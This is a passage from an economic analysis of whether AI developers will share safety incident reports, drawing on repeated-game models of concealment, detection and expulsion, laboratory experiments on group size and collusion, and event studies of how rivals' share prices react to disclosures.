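The effect of the number of developers reverses when lessons overlap and detection also gets worse. A firm that conceals an incident in the pool of 30 then has a 5% chance of losing 1.2 a round, which deters only a very patient firm. If lessons add up, the same fall in detection leaves deterrence roughly equal across the three pools, because the amount a firm could lose grows about as fast as the chance of losing it shrinks.

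We cannot tell from the models which row describes AI. After Anthropic explained the flaw in Irregular's exercises, an account from Google would have repeated some of the same information. Faults in a coding agent and a video generator probably have much less in common.

Naghizadeh and Liu point out that when firms' lessons overlap, full disclosure by everyone may no longer be best for the group. With the figures in the table, the total payoff is highest when all three firms share in a pool of three, four share in a pool of six, and six share in a pool of 30. Each further report subtracts 0.8 from the total payoff and gives the other firms very little new information. A large pool could therefore do without reports from many members if the firms knew in advance whose reports would be repetitive, but they usually wouldn't.

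The falling detection rates are also an assumption, and they may not hold when members can report suspicions on the platform, because a larger pool has more members watching each firm. Suppose each of the other members notices a concealment with probability 0.6, independently of the rest, and the pool acts when more than half of them accuse the same firm. The pool then catches 36% of concealments with three members, 68% with six and 86% with 30.

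But it has fewer than it seems if they all rely on the same newspaper article. Watching also takes staff time. An assessor who can check only one firm a round catches a given concealment with probability 1/N, and with overlapping lessons the required discount factor then rises from 0.77 with three firms to 0.81 with six and 0.95 with 30. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the theory, explains that the prospects for cooperation in a large group depend roughly on how much information the group gets per member, compared with how heavily members discount the future. If the assessor's budget grew with membership, *p* would not have to fall.

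Late discovery also weakens the threat. If the other firms discover every concealment one round late, a firm can conceal twice before they respond. In the pool of six with overlapping lessons, this raises the required discount factor from 0.41 to 0.64, about as much as if the other firms caught only 40% of concealments immediately.

The discount factor, δ, depends on the interest rate and on how likely a firm is to keep needing the pool. If a firm sees a 30% chance each year that the pool will break up or that the firm will get too far ahead to need it, its δ is at most 0.7 when rounds last a year. If lessons overlap and detection falls as the pool grows, a δ of 0.7 is high enough to sustain sharing among six firms but far too low for 30. More frequent exchanges would help both pools, because less can change between rounds.

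### Why a sharing pool differs from a price cartel

Economists usually expect cooperation among competitors to get harder as their number grows, and the standard example is a cartel that fixes prices. In general, according to Wolitzky, a threat like the one above deters cheating if the one-time gain from cheating is no more than δ/(1 − δ) times what the cheat loses in each later round. Suppose N firms sell the same product, charge the monopoly price and split a profit of 1 equally each round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gains 1 − 1/N once by taking the whole profit. A price war then leaves every firm with no profit, so the cheat loses 1/N in each later round. The threat therefore works if δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.67 for three firms, 0.83 for six and 0.97 for 30.

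Cartel theory is a poor guide to an incident-sharing pool whose reports stay confidential. A cartel member that cheats takes the other members' customers, so the temptation to cheat grows with the number of members, while each member's share of the profit shrinks. A firm that conceals an incident avoids the burden of its own report, which is the same in a pool of any size. Wolitzky notes that when members observe everything and neither the temptation to cheat nor the benefit of cooperating depends on the number of members, the patience needed to sustain cooperation does not depend on it either.

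It may be a better guide to public disclosure. If 29 developers publish embarrassing accounts and the thirtieth publishes nothing, the thirtieth could attract customers from all of them. Something similar could happen inside a pool if members quoted one another's reports in sales meetings. Rules that stop members from using the information to compete therefore protect individual firms, and they also stop the temptation to conceal incidents from growing as membership grows.

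The few largest developers also have an advantage because they probably exchange more than one kind of information with one another. Suppose sharing a routine warning lowers a member's payoff by 0.4, sharing an account of an embarrassing incident lowers it by 1.6, and each kind of information is worth 2 to a member when everyone shares. If violations are always detected, sustaining the exchange of routine warnings requires a δ of 0.2, and sustaining the exchange of embarrassing accounts requires 0.8. If the members agree to end both exchanges as soon as anyone breaks either, a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain both. Linking the exchanges helps because members have more than enough reason to keep up the routine one. Wolitzky describes the same effect among firms that compete in several markets, and notes that it disappears if the markets are identical and everyone observes everything.

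These calculations assume that all members are equally patient. Haag and Lagunoff (2003), in *On the Size and Structure of Group Cooperation*, study groups whose members differ in patience. Such differences matter a great deal when one firm hiding an incident ends sharing for everybody. If each firm has a 5% chance of being too impatient to share, the chance that a pool contains at least one such firm is 14% with three members, 26% with six and 79% with 30.

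### False alarms and quiet rounds

The same weakness appears when the pool makes mistakes. Suppose an assessor wrongly flags 2% of the members that disclosed everything, and a single flag permanently ends sharing. The second row of the table below shows how long a pool lasts on average if no member conceals anything. The last two rows use overlapping lessons and repeat the earlier calculation with false alarms included.

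| | 3 firms | 6 firms | 30 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong accusation in a round | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| Average number of rounds until the first one | 17 | 9 | 2 |
| Discount factor needed, detection certain | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Discount factor needed, detection falls | 0.57 | 0.73 | none is high enough |

With quarterly rounds, an honest pool of three would last about four years and an honest pool of 30 about half a year. Members who expect the pool to collapse soon anyway have little to lose by concealing incidents, so the pool of 30 now needs a discount factor of 0.73, up from 0.40, even though the assessor still catches every concealment. If the assessor catches only 5% of concealments, no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile under this rule.

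Punishing everyone is even less practical when members can see only a total, such as the number of reports the pool received. Suppose each member has something to report with probability 0.7 in each round. A pool of three expects about two reports per round, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so a missing report may stand out. A pool of 30 expects 21, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Among 10,000 releasers, the standard deviation would be about 46, and nobody could notice one missing report. Wolitzky describes a theorem, proved with Takuo Sugaya, which implies that if a group can reward and punish its members only collectively, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as N grows. The requirement is much milder if the group can tell who did what and respond to that member alone.

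A pool can also punish its members when nobody has been accused. *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods* (Wang and Zudenkova, 2014) models a group in which each member has something to contribute only in some rounds, and nobody else knows when. One of its examples is an alliance of intelligence services, each of which may have learned something about a common threat. A single contribution is enough for everyone. When a round passes without one, the members stop contributing for a while, even though perhaps none of them had anything to contribute.

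In this model, adding a member makes keeping quiet more tempting, because someone else is more likely to speak up. It also makes cooperation more valuable, because each member can count on more help in the rounds when it has nothing to contribute. Wang and Zudenkova show that, when the burden of contributing is moderate, in small groups the value of extra help outweighs the temptation to keep quiet, but in large groups it does not.

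An example with invented figures shows the result. Suppose a member has something to share in 30% of rounds, sharing costs it 1, and a report is worth 5 to each member that had nothing. Cooperation ends permanently after any round without a report. The discount factor required to sustain sharing is 0.97 with two members, 0.72 with three, 0.69 with four, 0.76 with six and more than 0.999 with 30, so sharing is easiest to sustain in a group of four. When one member of that group withholds a report, no one else reports about a third of the time, whereas in a group of 30 someone else almost always does.

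The assumption that one report is enough fits a fault that many developers share, such as a flaw in a testing company's exercises, but not a pool in which developers learn something different from each incident. Wang and Zudenkova also consider members who act in turn and contribute only if nobody before them has. This avoids duplicate reports and makes cooperation easier, but for a wide range of costs, cooperation is still easiest in groups of intermediate size.

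A pool can soften the punishment to limit the damage from its mistakes. Wang and Zudenkova recommend the shortest interruption that still deters members from keeping quiet. In *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, a model of people who meet in pairs, a failure leads to punishment only with some probability. Welfare still falls as mistakes become more common and as the gain from cheating rises. A pool that rarely catches anyone can't make the punishment very mild, because a rare penalty has to be severe to deter.

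### Exclusion and who pays for it

A pool that can identify the offender can expel it and continue sharing. If outsiders cannot read the pool's reports, the offender loses exactly as much from expulsion as it would from a complete breakdown, so the thresholds in the first table still apply. The other members lose only the reports the offender would have shared.

The remaining firms lose less when the pool is larger. When a pool of three expels one firm, each of the others loses half of the lessons it used to receive. The loss is a fifth in a pool of six and about 3% in a pool of 30. The table gives each remaining member's net benefit per round, after the cost of its own report.

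| Size of pool before the expulsion | Lessons add up: before and after | Lessons overlap: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.2 and 3.2 | 1.14 and 1.08 |
| 30 | 28.2 and 27.2 | 1.20 and 1.20 |

In a pool of three firms, expelling one may end the pool. The remaining two need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.8 to keep sharing with each other, even if they detect every concealment. Firms with a δ of 0.6 could sustain a pool of three but not a pool of two. The offender can therefore propose that the others forgive it, and they would be better off agreeing. A firm that foresees this will not be deterred by the threat of expulsion. Wolitzky surveys models that allow only punishments the members would not want to renegotiate, which rules out many of the harshest threats.

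Six firms whose incidents teach overlapping lessons would lose only about 5% of their net benefit by expelling one. A pool of that size could plausibly notice a concealment and expel the firm responsible without losing much. But the example assumes that every member is equally useful, which is not true of frontier developers. If the firm that concealed an incident runs far more agents than the others and has had most of the instructive incidents, the other five may prefer to keep it, even though it also has the most to conceal.

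According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, the threat of exclusion strongly supports cooperation in small groups because members can observe one another accurately. Small groups do make offenders easier to detect, but by the arithmetic above, the members of a very small group who exclude an offender may suffer almost as much as the offender. A pool of 30 would lose little by excluding an offender but may not be able to identify it.

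Suspension avoids much of this loss. The pool can require an offender to keep reporting while it receives nothing, so the other members lose no lessons. If detection is certain, a one-round suspension deters concealment at the same discount factor as permanent expulsion, 0.41 for six firms with overlapping lessons. If members detect only 40% of concealments and the discount factor is 0.9, the suspension must last two rounds. The offender would accept this because the later benefits of membership outweigh two unrewarded reports. It could still pretend to have had no incidents during the suspension, so this penalty works best where someone else can check.

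Expulsion and suspension are weak sanctions if an excluded firm can still get the information. For example, a firm outside the pool might get half the value of what members share from published summaries or from staff who change jobs. The discount factor needed in the pool of six would then rise from 0.41 to 0.83, even if detection were certain. A group that relies on public disclosure needs some other sanction, because an excluded firm can still see everything members disclose.

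Someone also has to investigate, accuse the firm and put up with its anger. Unlike an ordinary broken contract, concealment has no particular victim, because every member misses the same report. Under the definition in *The Evolution of Norms*, a social norm obliges even people whom the offence did not harm to punish the offender. Without such an obligation, each member may wait for another to act. When lessons overlap, making a concealer share again is worth 0.5 to each other member in a pool of three, 0.06 in a pool of six and almost nothing in a pool of 30. Members of a large pool can then easily do without the offender's reports, so they have little reason to pursue it.

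The members could pay someone to enforce the rules. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add an enforcer to a model of a cooperating community and examine what would motivate it to punish offenders. As Wolitzky explains, a threat to end all cooperation after one offence gives the enforcer no reason to punish, because cooperation ends whether it acts or not. The best arrangement is closer to repentance, in that the enforcer punishes the offender, the offender cooperates for a round while the others hold back, and then everyone resumes cooperating. If the enforcer fails to act, cooperation does not resume, and the enforcer loses what it would have gained from it.

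A sharing pool's staff could have a similar reason to act if their funding depended on members continuing to share. But they would hesitate to punish a member that paid a large part of their budget. The average member's contribution falls from a sixth of the budget with six members to a thirtieth with 30, so the staff of a larger pool could more easily afford to lose one.

### Reputation when firms rarely meet

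Most releasers belong to no pool. They may still ask one another about incidents, for instance when one builds on another's model, but any two may deal with each other only once. In that case, a releaser that discovers it was misled has no later chance to retaliate, so any punishment has to come from someone else.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if members know only what has happened to them. In the simplest arrangement, a member that meets a cheat starts cheating too, its later partners do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the member that started it. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) showed that a version of this contagion can sustain cooperation among players who cannot recognise one another. This version does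 not require players to be extremely patient, and it still works with a small amount of noise.

Contagion spreads fairly fast. If firms meet in random pairs, the number that have turned to cheating can at most double each round, so cheating takes at least three rounds to spread through a group of six firms, five rounds for 30 firms and 14 for 10,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss that begins after three rounds is worth 73% of what it would be if it began immediately, and one that begins after 14 rounds is worth 23%. If a firm instead had to wait until it met the firm that cheated it again, it would wait five rounds on average in a group of six and almost 10,000 rounds in a group of 10,000.

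Some firms may never share, whatever happens. Wolitzky reports another result, obtained with Sugaya, that if each member of an anonymous group has even a small independent chance of always cheating, almost nobody cooperates once the group is large enough, however patient the others are. The group cannot tell one additional cheat from ordinary variation in the number of such members, so its behaviour hardly changes and the cheat goes unpunished. If the chance is 1%, there is a 94% probability that a group of six developers includes no such firm, while a group of 10,000 releasers includes about 100.

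A firm that rarely meets the same partner twice learns too little about any of them from its own dealings, so knowing who the other party is does not solve the problem by itself. Firms also need to learn how their partners have treated others. Wolitzky finds that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions if members can tell one another which firms are in good standing. The usual historical example is the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who employed agents overseas. The economist Avner Greif argued that the merchants passed on news about their agents and that an agent who cheated one of them could expect the others to stop hiring him.

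A shared register could inform releasers about each other's conduct, as letters did for merchants, but its usefulness depends on what it records. If releaser A refuses to share with B because B concealed an incident, a register that lists only refusals makes A look as bad as B. Wolitzky shows that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a record of only each member's own actions cannot support cooperation in any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each member would do worse by acting otherwise. A record that also shows what the other party did can support cooperation in nearly any game. The problem is much smaller if members punish an offender by refusing to deal with it at all, since a firm gains nothing by breaking off contact with a partner it expects to share honestly.

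A register also has to track each firm over time. Someone who releases models and has a bad record can open a new account under another name, which OpenAI or Google could hardly do. Wolitzky describes giving newcomers worse terms at first as one remedy. A sharing pool could ask them to contribute a few reports before they receive any. This would discourage name changes, but it would also discourage honest newcomers, and a hobbyist who has had no incidents would have no reports to contribute.

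Members of a register may also not report one another honestly. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and a study that Wolitzky cites found strong evidence that sellers retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings. In 2008, eBay began allowing only buyers to give ratings. AI developers can't easily be split into two such groups, because each one both supplies and uses incident reports. Retaliation is also easier when there are few developers, because a firm can often guess who accused it.

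Even an accurate register may hurt the reputations of the wrong firms. Suppose that developer A had ten incidents last year and shared eight, while developer B had 40 and shared four. Someone who counts reports will conclude that B is twice as safe as A, although B had four times as many incidents and was less candid about them. If customers and partners read the register this way, each report makes the developer that shared it look worse, and developers that want a good reputation have a reason to conceal incidents.

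Observers need some evidence from outside the developer to tell candour from a bad safety record. Suppose outside testers and affected organisations independently find half of all incidents. They find five at developer A, which had already shared four of them, and 20 at developer B, which had already shared two. The proportion already shared, 80% against 10%, measures candour regardless of how many incidents each firm had. It also helps to know how many test runs a developer searched. Three incidents in Anthropic's search of more than 140,000 test runs is a far lower rate than three in a search of 100.

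Journalists, customers and outside testers can make such comparisons for six developers, each of which has enough known incidents to give a meaningful percentage. But they cannot tell whether a releaser with one reported incident and no outside scrutiny is unusually honest or unusually careless.

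## Laboratory experiments on group size

In the models so far, firms calculate correctly and expect others to do the same. Laboratory experiments put people, usually students, in the firms' place. Participants earn money or course credit depending on how they and the others play. The experimenter can put similar people into groups of different sizes, which nobody can do with the firms in an industry.

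In public-good games, larger groups often cooperate at least as much as smaller ones. In games between competing sellers, cooperation is common with two players and rare with four. Much of this difference comes from other things that change when the experimenter adds a player. Incident sharing resembles both kinds of game in some respects.

### Contributing to a group account

In a standard public-good game, each player receives some tokens every round and divides them between a private account, which pays only that player, and a group account, which pays everyone. Suppose a token pays its owner 1 cent in the private account but pays every member 0.3 cents in the group account. A player who contributes a token loses 0.7 cents, whatever the others do. The group receives 1.2 cents from that token if it has four members and 30 cents if it has 100. Economists call the ratio of 0.3 to 1 the marginal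 per capita return ("the return" below).

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran 87 of these games with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each player had 50 tokens a round, usually for ten rounds. To manage groups of 100, they let most rounds last several days and rewarded players with course credit, up to three points on the final grade. Players saw their group's total contribution but not who had contributed it.

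The table shows average contributions as a share of all tokens, taken from *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015), which reanalyses the same data. The last column shows how many tokens the other players must each contribute, on average, for someone who contributes one token to earn as much as if nobody had contributed.

| Group size | Contributed, return 0.75 | Contributed, return 0.30 | Tokens needed from each other player, return 0.30 |
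|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 43% | 18% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 44% | 26% | 0.26 |
| 40 | 39% | 44% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 38% | 40% | 0.02 |

At the lower return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than twice as much as groups of four. At the higher return of 0.75, group size made no clear difference. Isaac and colleagues suggest that people contribute partly to encourage others to contribute, and are more willing to do so when a small contribution from each of the others would cover their loss. At a return of 0.30, adding players greatly reduces the contribution needed from each. At 0.75, that contribution is only 0.11 tokens even in a group of four, so adding players can reduce it only slightly.

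They tested this idea by giving groups of 40 a return of 0.03, which raises the requirement to 0.83 tokens. Contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds, to the low levels they had seen in groups of four with a return of 0.30. Encouragement can't be the whole explanation, because some players still contributed everything in the last round, when nobody can encourage anyone. In the groups of 100 shown in detail, 15 to 20% of players did so, while nearly 40% contributed nothing.

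The results for large groups don't seem to come from the unusual procedure. Three groups of 40 played for cash in a single sitting and contributed more than the groups playing for credit. The slow version counted a missed round as a contribution of zero, and in the later rounds more than a third of the members of the largest groups missed one. A developer that never gets around to writing up an incident has the same effect on others as one that conceals it on purpose.

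### Why small groups can still do better

Nosenzo and colleagues looked more closely at small groups. In their experiment, 364 students at the University of Nottingham played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, stayed in the same group throughout and saw what every member had contributed. At a return of 0.30, larger groups contributed more, as in the earlier experiment. Groups of eight contributed 23% of their tokens and groups of four 11%. At a return of 0.75, groups of eight contributed the least, at 49%, compared with 65% for groups of four, 55% for groups of three and 72% for pairs.

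At the higher return, first-round contributions were similar in groups of every size, between 71% and 77%. Contributions held fairly steady in pairs until the last round but declined in larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. One explanation Nosenzo and colleagues discuss is that many people cooperate only as long as others do, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does not. At the lower return, contributions started at 52% in groups of eight and 40% in groups of four, and both ended close to zero.

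If sharing pools behaved like this, one with eight willing members might start as well as one with four but be harder to keep going. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because the difference between groups of four and groups of eight at the higher return is significant only at the 10% level and could be chance, and groups of three contributed less than groups of four. The strongest evidence is that pairs contributed more than groups of eight. Pairs also contributed significantly more than groups of three, but not significantly more than groups of four.

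It is also unclear why Isaac and colleagues saw no decline with group size at the same return. Their smallest groups had four members, so they could not compare pairs with larger groups. Their players also saw only group totals, and people may react less strongly when they can't tell who contributed too little.

### When each member's return shrinks

All of these comparisons hold each member's return from a contribution fixed, so a new member benefits without reducing what the others receive. Many shared benefits do not work this way. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups contributed a smaller share of their tokens when each member's return shrank as the group grew, but that group size had no such effect on its own. Four players with a return of 0.75 contributed 50% of their tokens, while ten players with a return of 0.30 contributed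 29%. In both cases, each contributed token produced three tokens for the group, divided among four people in the first case and ten in the second.

Dividing a fixed benefit among more players does not always reduce contributions. In the 1994 experiment, groups of 40 with a return of 0.75 per player contributed almost the same share of their tokens as groups of 100 with a return of 0.30. A contributed token was worth 30 to the group as a whole in both cases. A smaller return seems to matter most when it makes a contributor depend on many more of the other players.

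An incident report benefits each firm that reads it by the same amount however many firms there are, as long as the lesson is new to that firm. The firm that wrote the report may benefit less as firms are added, because its share of the industry-wide loss may fall. In the games above, a token always gives the contributor and each other member the same amount. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), as Nosenzo and colleagues mention, set one return for the contributor and another for everyone else. That is closer to incident sharing, but they compared only groups of two and four.

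### Competing sellers

In a market game, each player runs a firm and chooses how much to produce or what price to charge. The firms cooperate by holding back output to keep the price high. When they do this without any agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

Adding firms makes this harder in a way that doesn't occur in the public-good games. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. Total profit is highest when total output is 50. The table shows what each firm earns if they divide that output equally, and what one firm can earn by producing more while the others keep to their equal shares.

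| Number of firms | Profit when all hold back | Profit of a firm that breaks ranks | Gain from breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 1,406 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 833 | 1,111 | 33% |
| 4 | 625 | 977 | 56% |

In a public-good game where each contributed token returns 0.30 tokens to every player, a player who keeps a token ends up with 0.7 tokens more than if they had contributed it, whatever the group size.

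Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001; final version 2004), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. They compared total output with the Nash equilibrium, where no firm can gain by changing only its own output. They found some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three usually produced about the equilibrium output. Markets with four or five firms never colluded and typically produced at least the equilibrium output.

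Later work compared experiments on a common scale, where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the firms' maximum joint profit. In his dissertation, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, Horstmann (2016) analysed ten earlier experiments that varied the number of firms and added two of his own. He found less collusion with three or four firms than with two, but no difference between three and four. In another experiment in the dissertation, three-firm markets scored about 0.22 lower on profits than two-firm markets.

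*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a literature review with two experiments involving 368 participants. It found that collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. An earlier analysis in the same line of research had reached the opposite conclusion about three and four firms, so the drop from three to four is probably small. Both analyses found that collusion fell from two firms to three.

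Applied directly to AI, these results would predict little sharing among either half a dozen frontier developers or thousands of others releasing models, because sellers in the laboratory stop cooperating before their number reaches six. But members of a sharing pool can talk to each other, which most of these sellers could not do.

Communication weakens the effect of group size. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, studied price competition among two, four, six and eight firms. Communication raised profits at every group size, and most when the number of firms was intermediate. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared markets in which two, four or six firms chose how much to produce. Without communication, two firms colluded more easily than four or six. When firms could exchange written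 messages, their number made no significant difference. If incident sharing works similarly, regular meetings could help a pool of six developers more than having two or three fewer members would.

### Separating numbers from incentives

The two kinds of experiment conflict partly because adding a player changes different incentives in each. In a public-good game with a fixed return to each member, a new member raises the total benefit of every contribution without changing the contributor's loss. In a market game, a new firm increases the temptation to stop cooperating. To isolate the effect of group size, an experiment has to hold both the temptation and the total benefit constant.

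For *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) recruited 142 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In one version, each player got 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did, while a lone defector got 18 and a lone cooperator got 6. These four payoffs were the same for every group size. Each person played 21 games and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Games lasted about a minute on average, and players did not know when each one would end.

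Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. The discount factor that cooperation requires is the same at every group size, so patience can't explain the fall. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute it to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each of the other players has an 80% chance of starting out cooperatively, the chance that they all do is 80% in a pair, 33% in a group of six, and 17% in a group of nine.

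With experience, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 in groups of three between the first seven games and the last seven. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate, and their members hardly ever all cooperated at the same time.

The payoffs also differ from those in the public-good games, because a player who switches to cooperating gives up 4 points and adds 8 to the others' total, however many others there are. In a pair, the partner receives all 8, while in a group of nine each of the others receives 1. This resembles a public-good game with a shrinking return, and like those games it favours small groups. Bonacich and colleagues (1976) ran dilemmas with up to nine players, some with a fixed total benefit from cooperating and others with a benefit that grew with the group. According to Nosenzo and colleagues, cooperation fell with group size in the first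 kind and rose in the second.

*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that, when incentives are held constant, the number of firms has no direct effect on output or profit among sellers who choose output. It attributes the earlier results to changes in incentives or in how noticeable the opportunity to collude is. The conflict with the 2025 result may be smaller than it seems, because Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a weaker effect of group size under payoffs that made cooperation harder in general, and sellers who choose output rarely cooperate much in groups of any size.

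Like the cartel models, the market games are a better guide to public disclosure than to a confidential sharing pool, which more closely resembles the public-good games. In either case, a developer deciding whether to join has to guess how many others will be candid. Martínez-Martínez and Normann isolate this difficulty.

They also found that cooperation fell sharply in sessions where players could choose any level of cooperation instead of all or nothing, even though a cautious player could then risk a little and build up. Partial cooperation tended to lead to more conflict. A developer can also share only part of an incident, for example by describing what happened and leaving out the cause. Other members could take such an account as a first step or as a reason to hold back themselves.

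### Punishment and who can see whom

In that experiment, players in groups of three or more could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected. They could respond only by defecting too, which hurt everyone.

Fehr and Gächter (2000) let players respond more precisely. After seeing what each of the others in their group of four had contributed, players could pay to reduce any individual's earnings. A player who cared only about money would never do this in the last round, or in groups that changed members every round. Many people paid anyway, mostly to punish those who had contributed little. Contributions fell towards zero without punishment but stayed much higher with it, coming close to the maximum in groups that kept the same members.

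Punishment could work less well in larger groups, because each member may leave punishing to others. Carpenter (2007) tested this with groups of five and ten, and varied how many of the others each member could observe. Large groups contributed no less than small ones, because their members punished almost as much. Contributions fell when members could observe fewer of the others.

Nosenzo and colleagues report average contributions in Carpenter's experiment. With a return of 0.375, groups of five contributed 37% and groups of ten 54%. With a return of 0.75, they contributed 50% and 70%. It is debatable how much weight these differences deserve, because Carpenter reshuffled the groups every round and people in the same session therefore influenced one another. A regression on the 2,100 individual choices, made by 210 people, finds a significant difference, but a test that treats each of the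 13 sessions as one observation does not. Neither analysis gives any sign that the larger groups contributed less.

*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* extends the comparison to groups of 4 and 40. When the return on a contribution stayed fixed, punishment remained effective in the groups of 40, whose members spent more on it. When the return shrank as the group grew, punishment lost much of its effect.

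Carpenter's result suggests that adding members to a sharing pool need not weaken its sanctions as long as members can still observe one another. But his subjects could see exactly how much someone had contributed. A developer that reads a rival's incident report does not know what the rival left out, so even in a pool of three it knows less about the other members' contributions than most players in these experiments did. A small pool has an advantage here only if its size makes concealment easier to detect.

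In an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), groups began with 16 members, who could vote by majority to expel someone to a separate group with poorer prospects. Contributions rose to nearly 100%, and earnings were well above those in groups that could not expel anyone. So a group nearly three times the size of the Frontier Model Forum's pilot can use expulsion effectively, at least when everyone's contribution is visible. The experiment did not compare groups of different sizes.

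Expulsion would also deprive a sharing pool of the expelled developer's future reports, whereas the group account in such a game loses nothing when a player who contributes nothing leaves. Pool members might therefore be slower to vote for expulsion than the students were.

### From students to developers

None of the experiments described here gives subjects an accident to disclose. A closer test would have some players suffer private failures at random, let them warn competitors or keep quiet, and vary the number of competitors. Most importantly, players would not know whether a silent competitor had anything to report. In the games above, a contribution of zero is always a choice, and other players can see it or infer it from the total if the rules allow.

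The stakes in these experiments were small. The Nottingham students earned about £12 on average, and participants in the 2025 study earned between €10 and €18. People may punish more readily when it costs them a few pence than a company would when it risks an important business relationship. Most experiments also make all players identical, although Horstmann and colleagues also found the decline from three firms to four among unequal firms.

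Short games may underestimate how much a few firms could cooperate in a long relationship. Friedman and colleagues (2015) had groups of two and three sellers play 1,200 rounds, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that some cooperation emerged after an early competitive phase. When Isaac and colleagues extended public-good games for groups of ten, contributions declined more slowly the more rounds remained. They fell from 58% to 7% in games of 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19% in one of 60 rounds. A developer might therefore share more if it expects to need its rivals' warnings for years than if it expects the race to build much more capable AI to end soon.

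Collusion collapses among three or more firms in experiments but can survive among that many in actual markets. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, call this the "collusion puzzle" and explain it partly by the fact that employees, not owners, make many of a firm's decisions. In their experiment, managers who were inclined to defer to authority colluded more when they received an informal nudge from above, with four firms as well as with two. A safety engineer whose chief executive has told staff to share incidents may likewise share them without calculating each time whether doing so benefits the company.

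## Market data on disclosure and rivals

The students in those experiments could lose a few pounds, whereas investors in a listed company can lose billions within hours of it announcing bad news. Its competitors' share prices may also rise or fall in response. Economists use these price changes to estimate rival gain, which matters to any developer considering public disclosure.

### How an event study works

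An event study compares how a company's share price moved around an announcement with how it would probably have moved without the announcement. Researchers use price data from the months before the announcement to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves. If the market rises 1% on the day of the announcement and the share falls 2%, the share did 3.2 percentage points worse than predicted. This difference is the abnormal return, and its sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

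The method works only for surprises. If a newspaper has already reported an incident, investors will have reacted before the company confirms it.

Bad news about one firm can help or hurt its competitors. Customers may switch to them, which economists call a competitive effect. Customers, investors and regulators may also decide that the whole industry is less safe than they thought, which economists call contagion. A competitor's share price reflects only the sum of the two effects, so an unchanged price could mean that neither occurred or that they cancelled out.

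The number of firms can determine whether a competitor gains more from new customers than it loses from contagion. Suppose all firms are the same size, and an incident costs one of them customers worth 6% of its value. Half of that business goes to competitors, and the customers who made up the other half stop buying the product. Contagion costs each competitor 0.5% of its value.

| Number of firms | Each competitor's gain from switching | Loss from contagion | Net effect on each competitor |
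|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% | +1.0% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.5% | +0.1% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.5% | −0.4% |

The competitors divide the customers who switch, but each suffers the full loss from contagion. That loss may depend on the number of firms, since customers probably learn more about the industry from an accident at one of three firms than from an accident at one of 30.

A firm that publicly discloses an incident loses ground to its competitors if they gain from the incident. It loses less ground if contagion hurts them too, but they would then prefer that the firm told only them.

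The effect is also harder to measure when an industry has few firms. Researchers sometimes compare a firm's shares with an index of its own industry instead of the whole market. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), a consultancy's note for lawyers, warns that this index may not be a neutral benchmark. For example, if bad news about the chipmaker Intel raises the share price of its rival AMD, an index that includes AMD will make Intel's loss look larger. If a firm's shares fall 3% on a day when the market is flat and its competitors rise 1%, comparing it with those competitors gives a loss of 4% rather than 3%. Nearly any index of an industry with only six firms has this problem.

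### Bankruptcies in concentrated industries

The best-known test of the two effects is Lang and Stulz (1992), *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, which studied bankruptcies of US firms between 1970 and 1989. When a firm announced its bankruptcy, its competitors' shares lost 1% on average, weighted by company size. The loss was larger in industries with heavy debts and in those where the bankrupt firm's shares had usually moved with its competitors' shares. But competitors gained in industries that had little debt and were highly concentrated, meaning that a few firms made most of the sales.

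Lenders seem to take a similar view. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that firms pay significantly more for new and renegotiated loans in the two years around a competitor's bankruptcy, especially in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies. The increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

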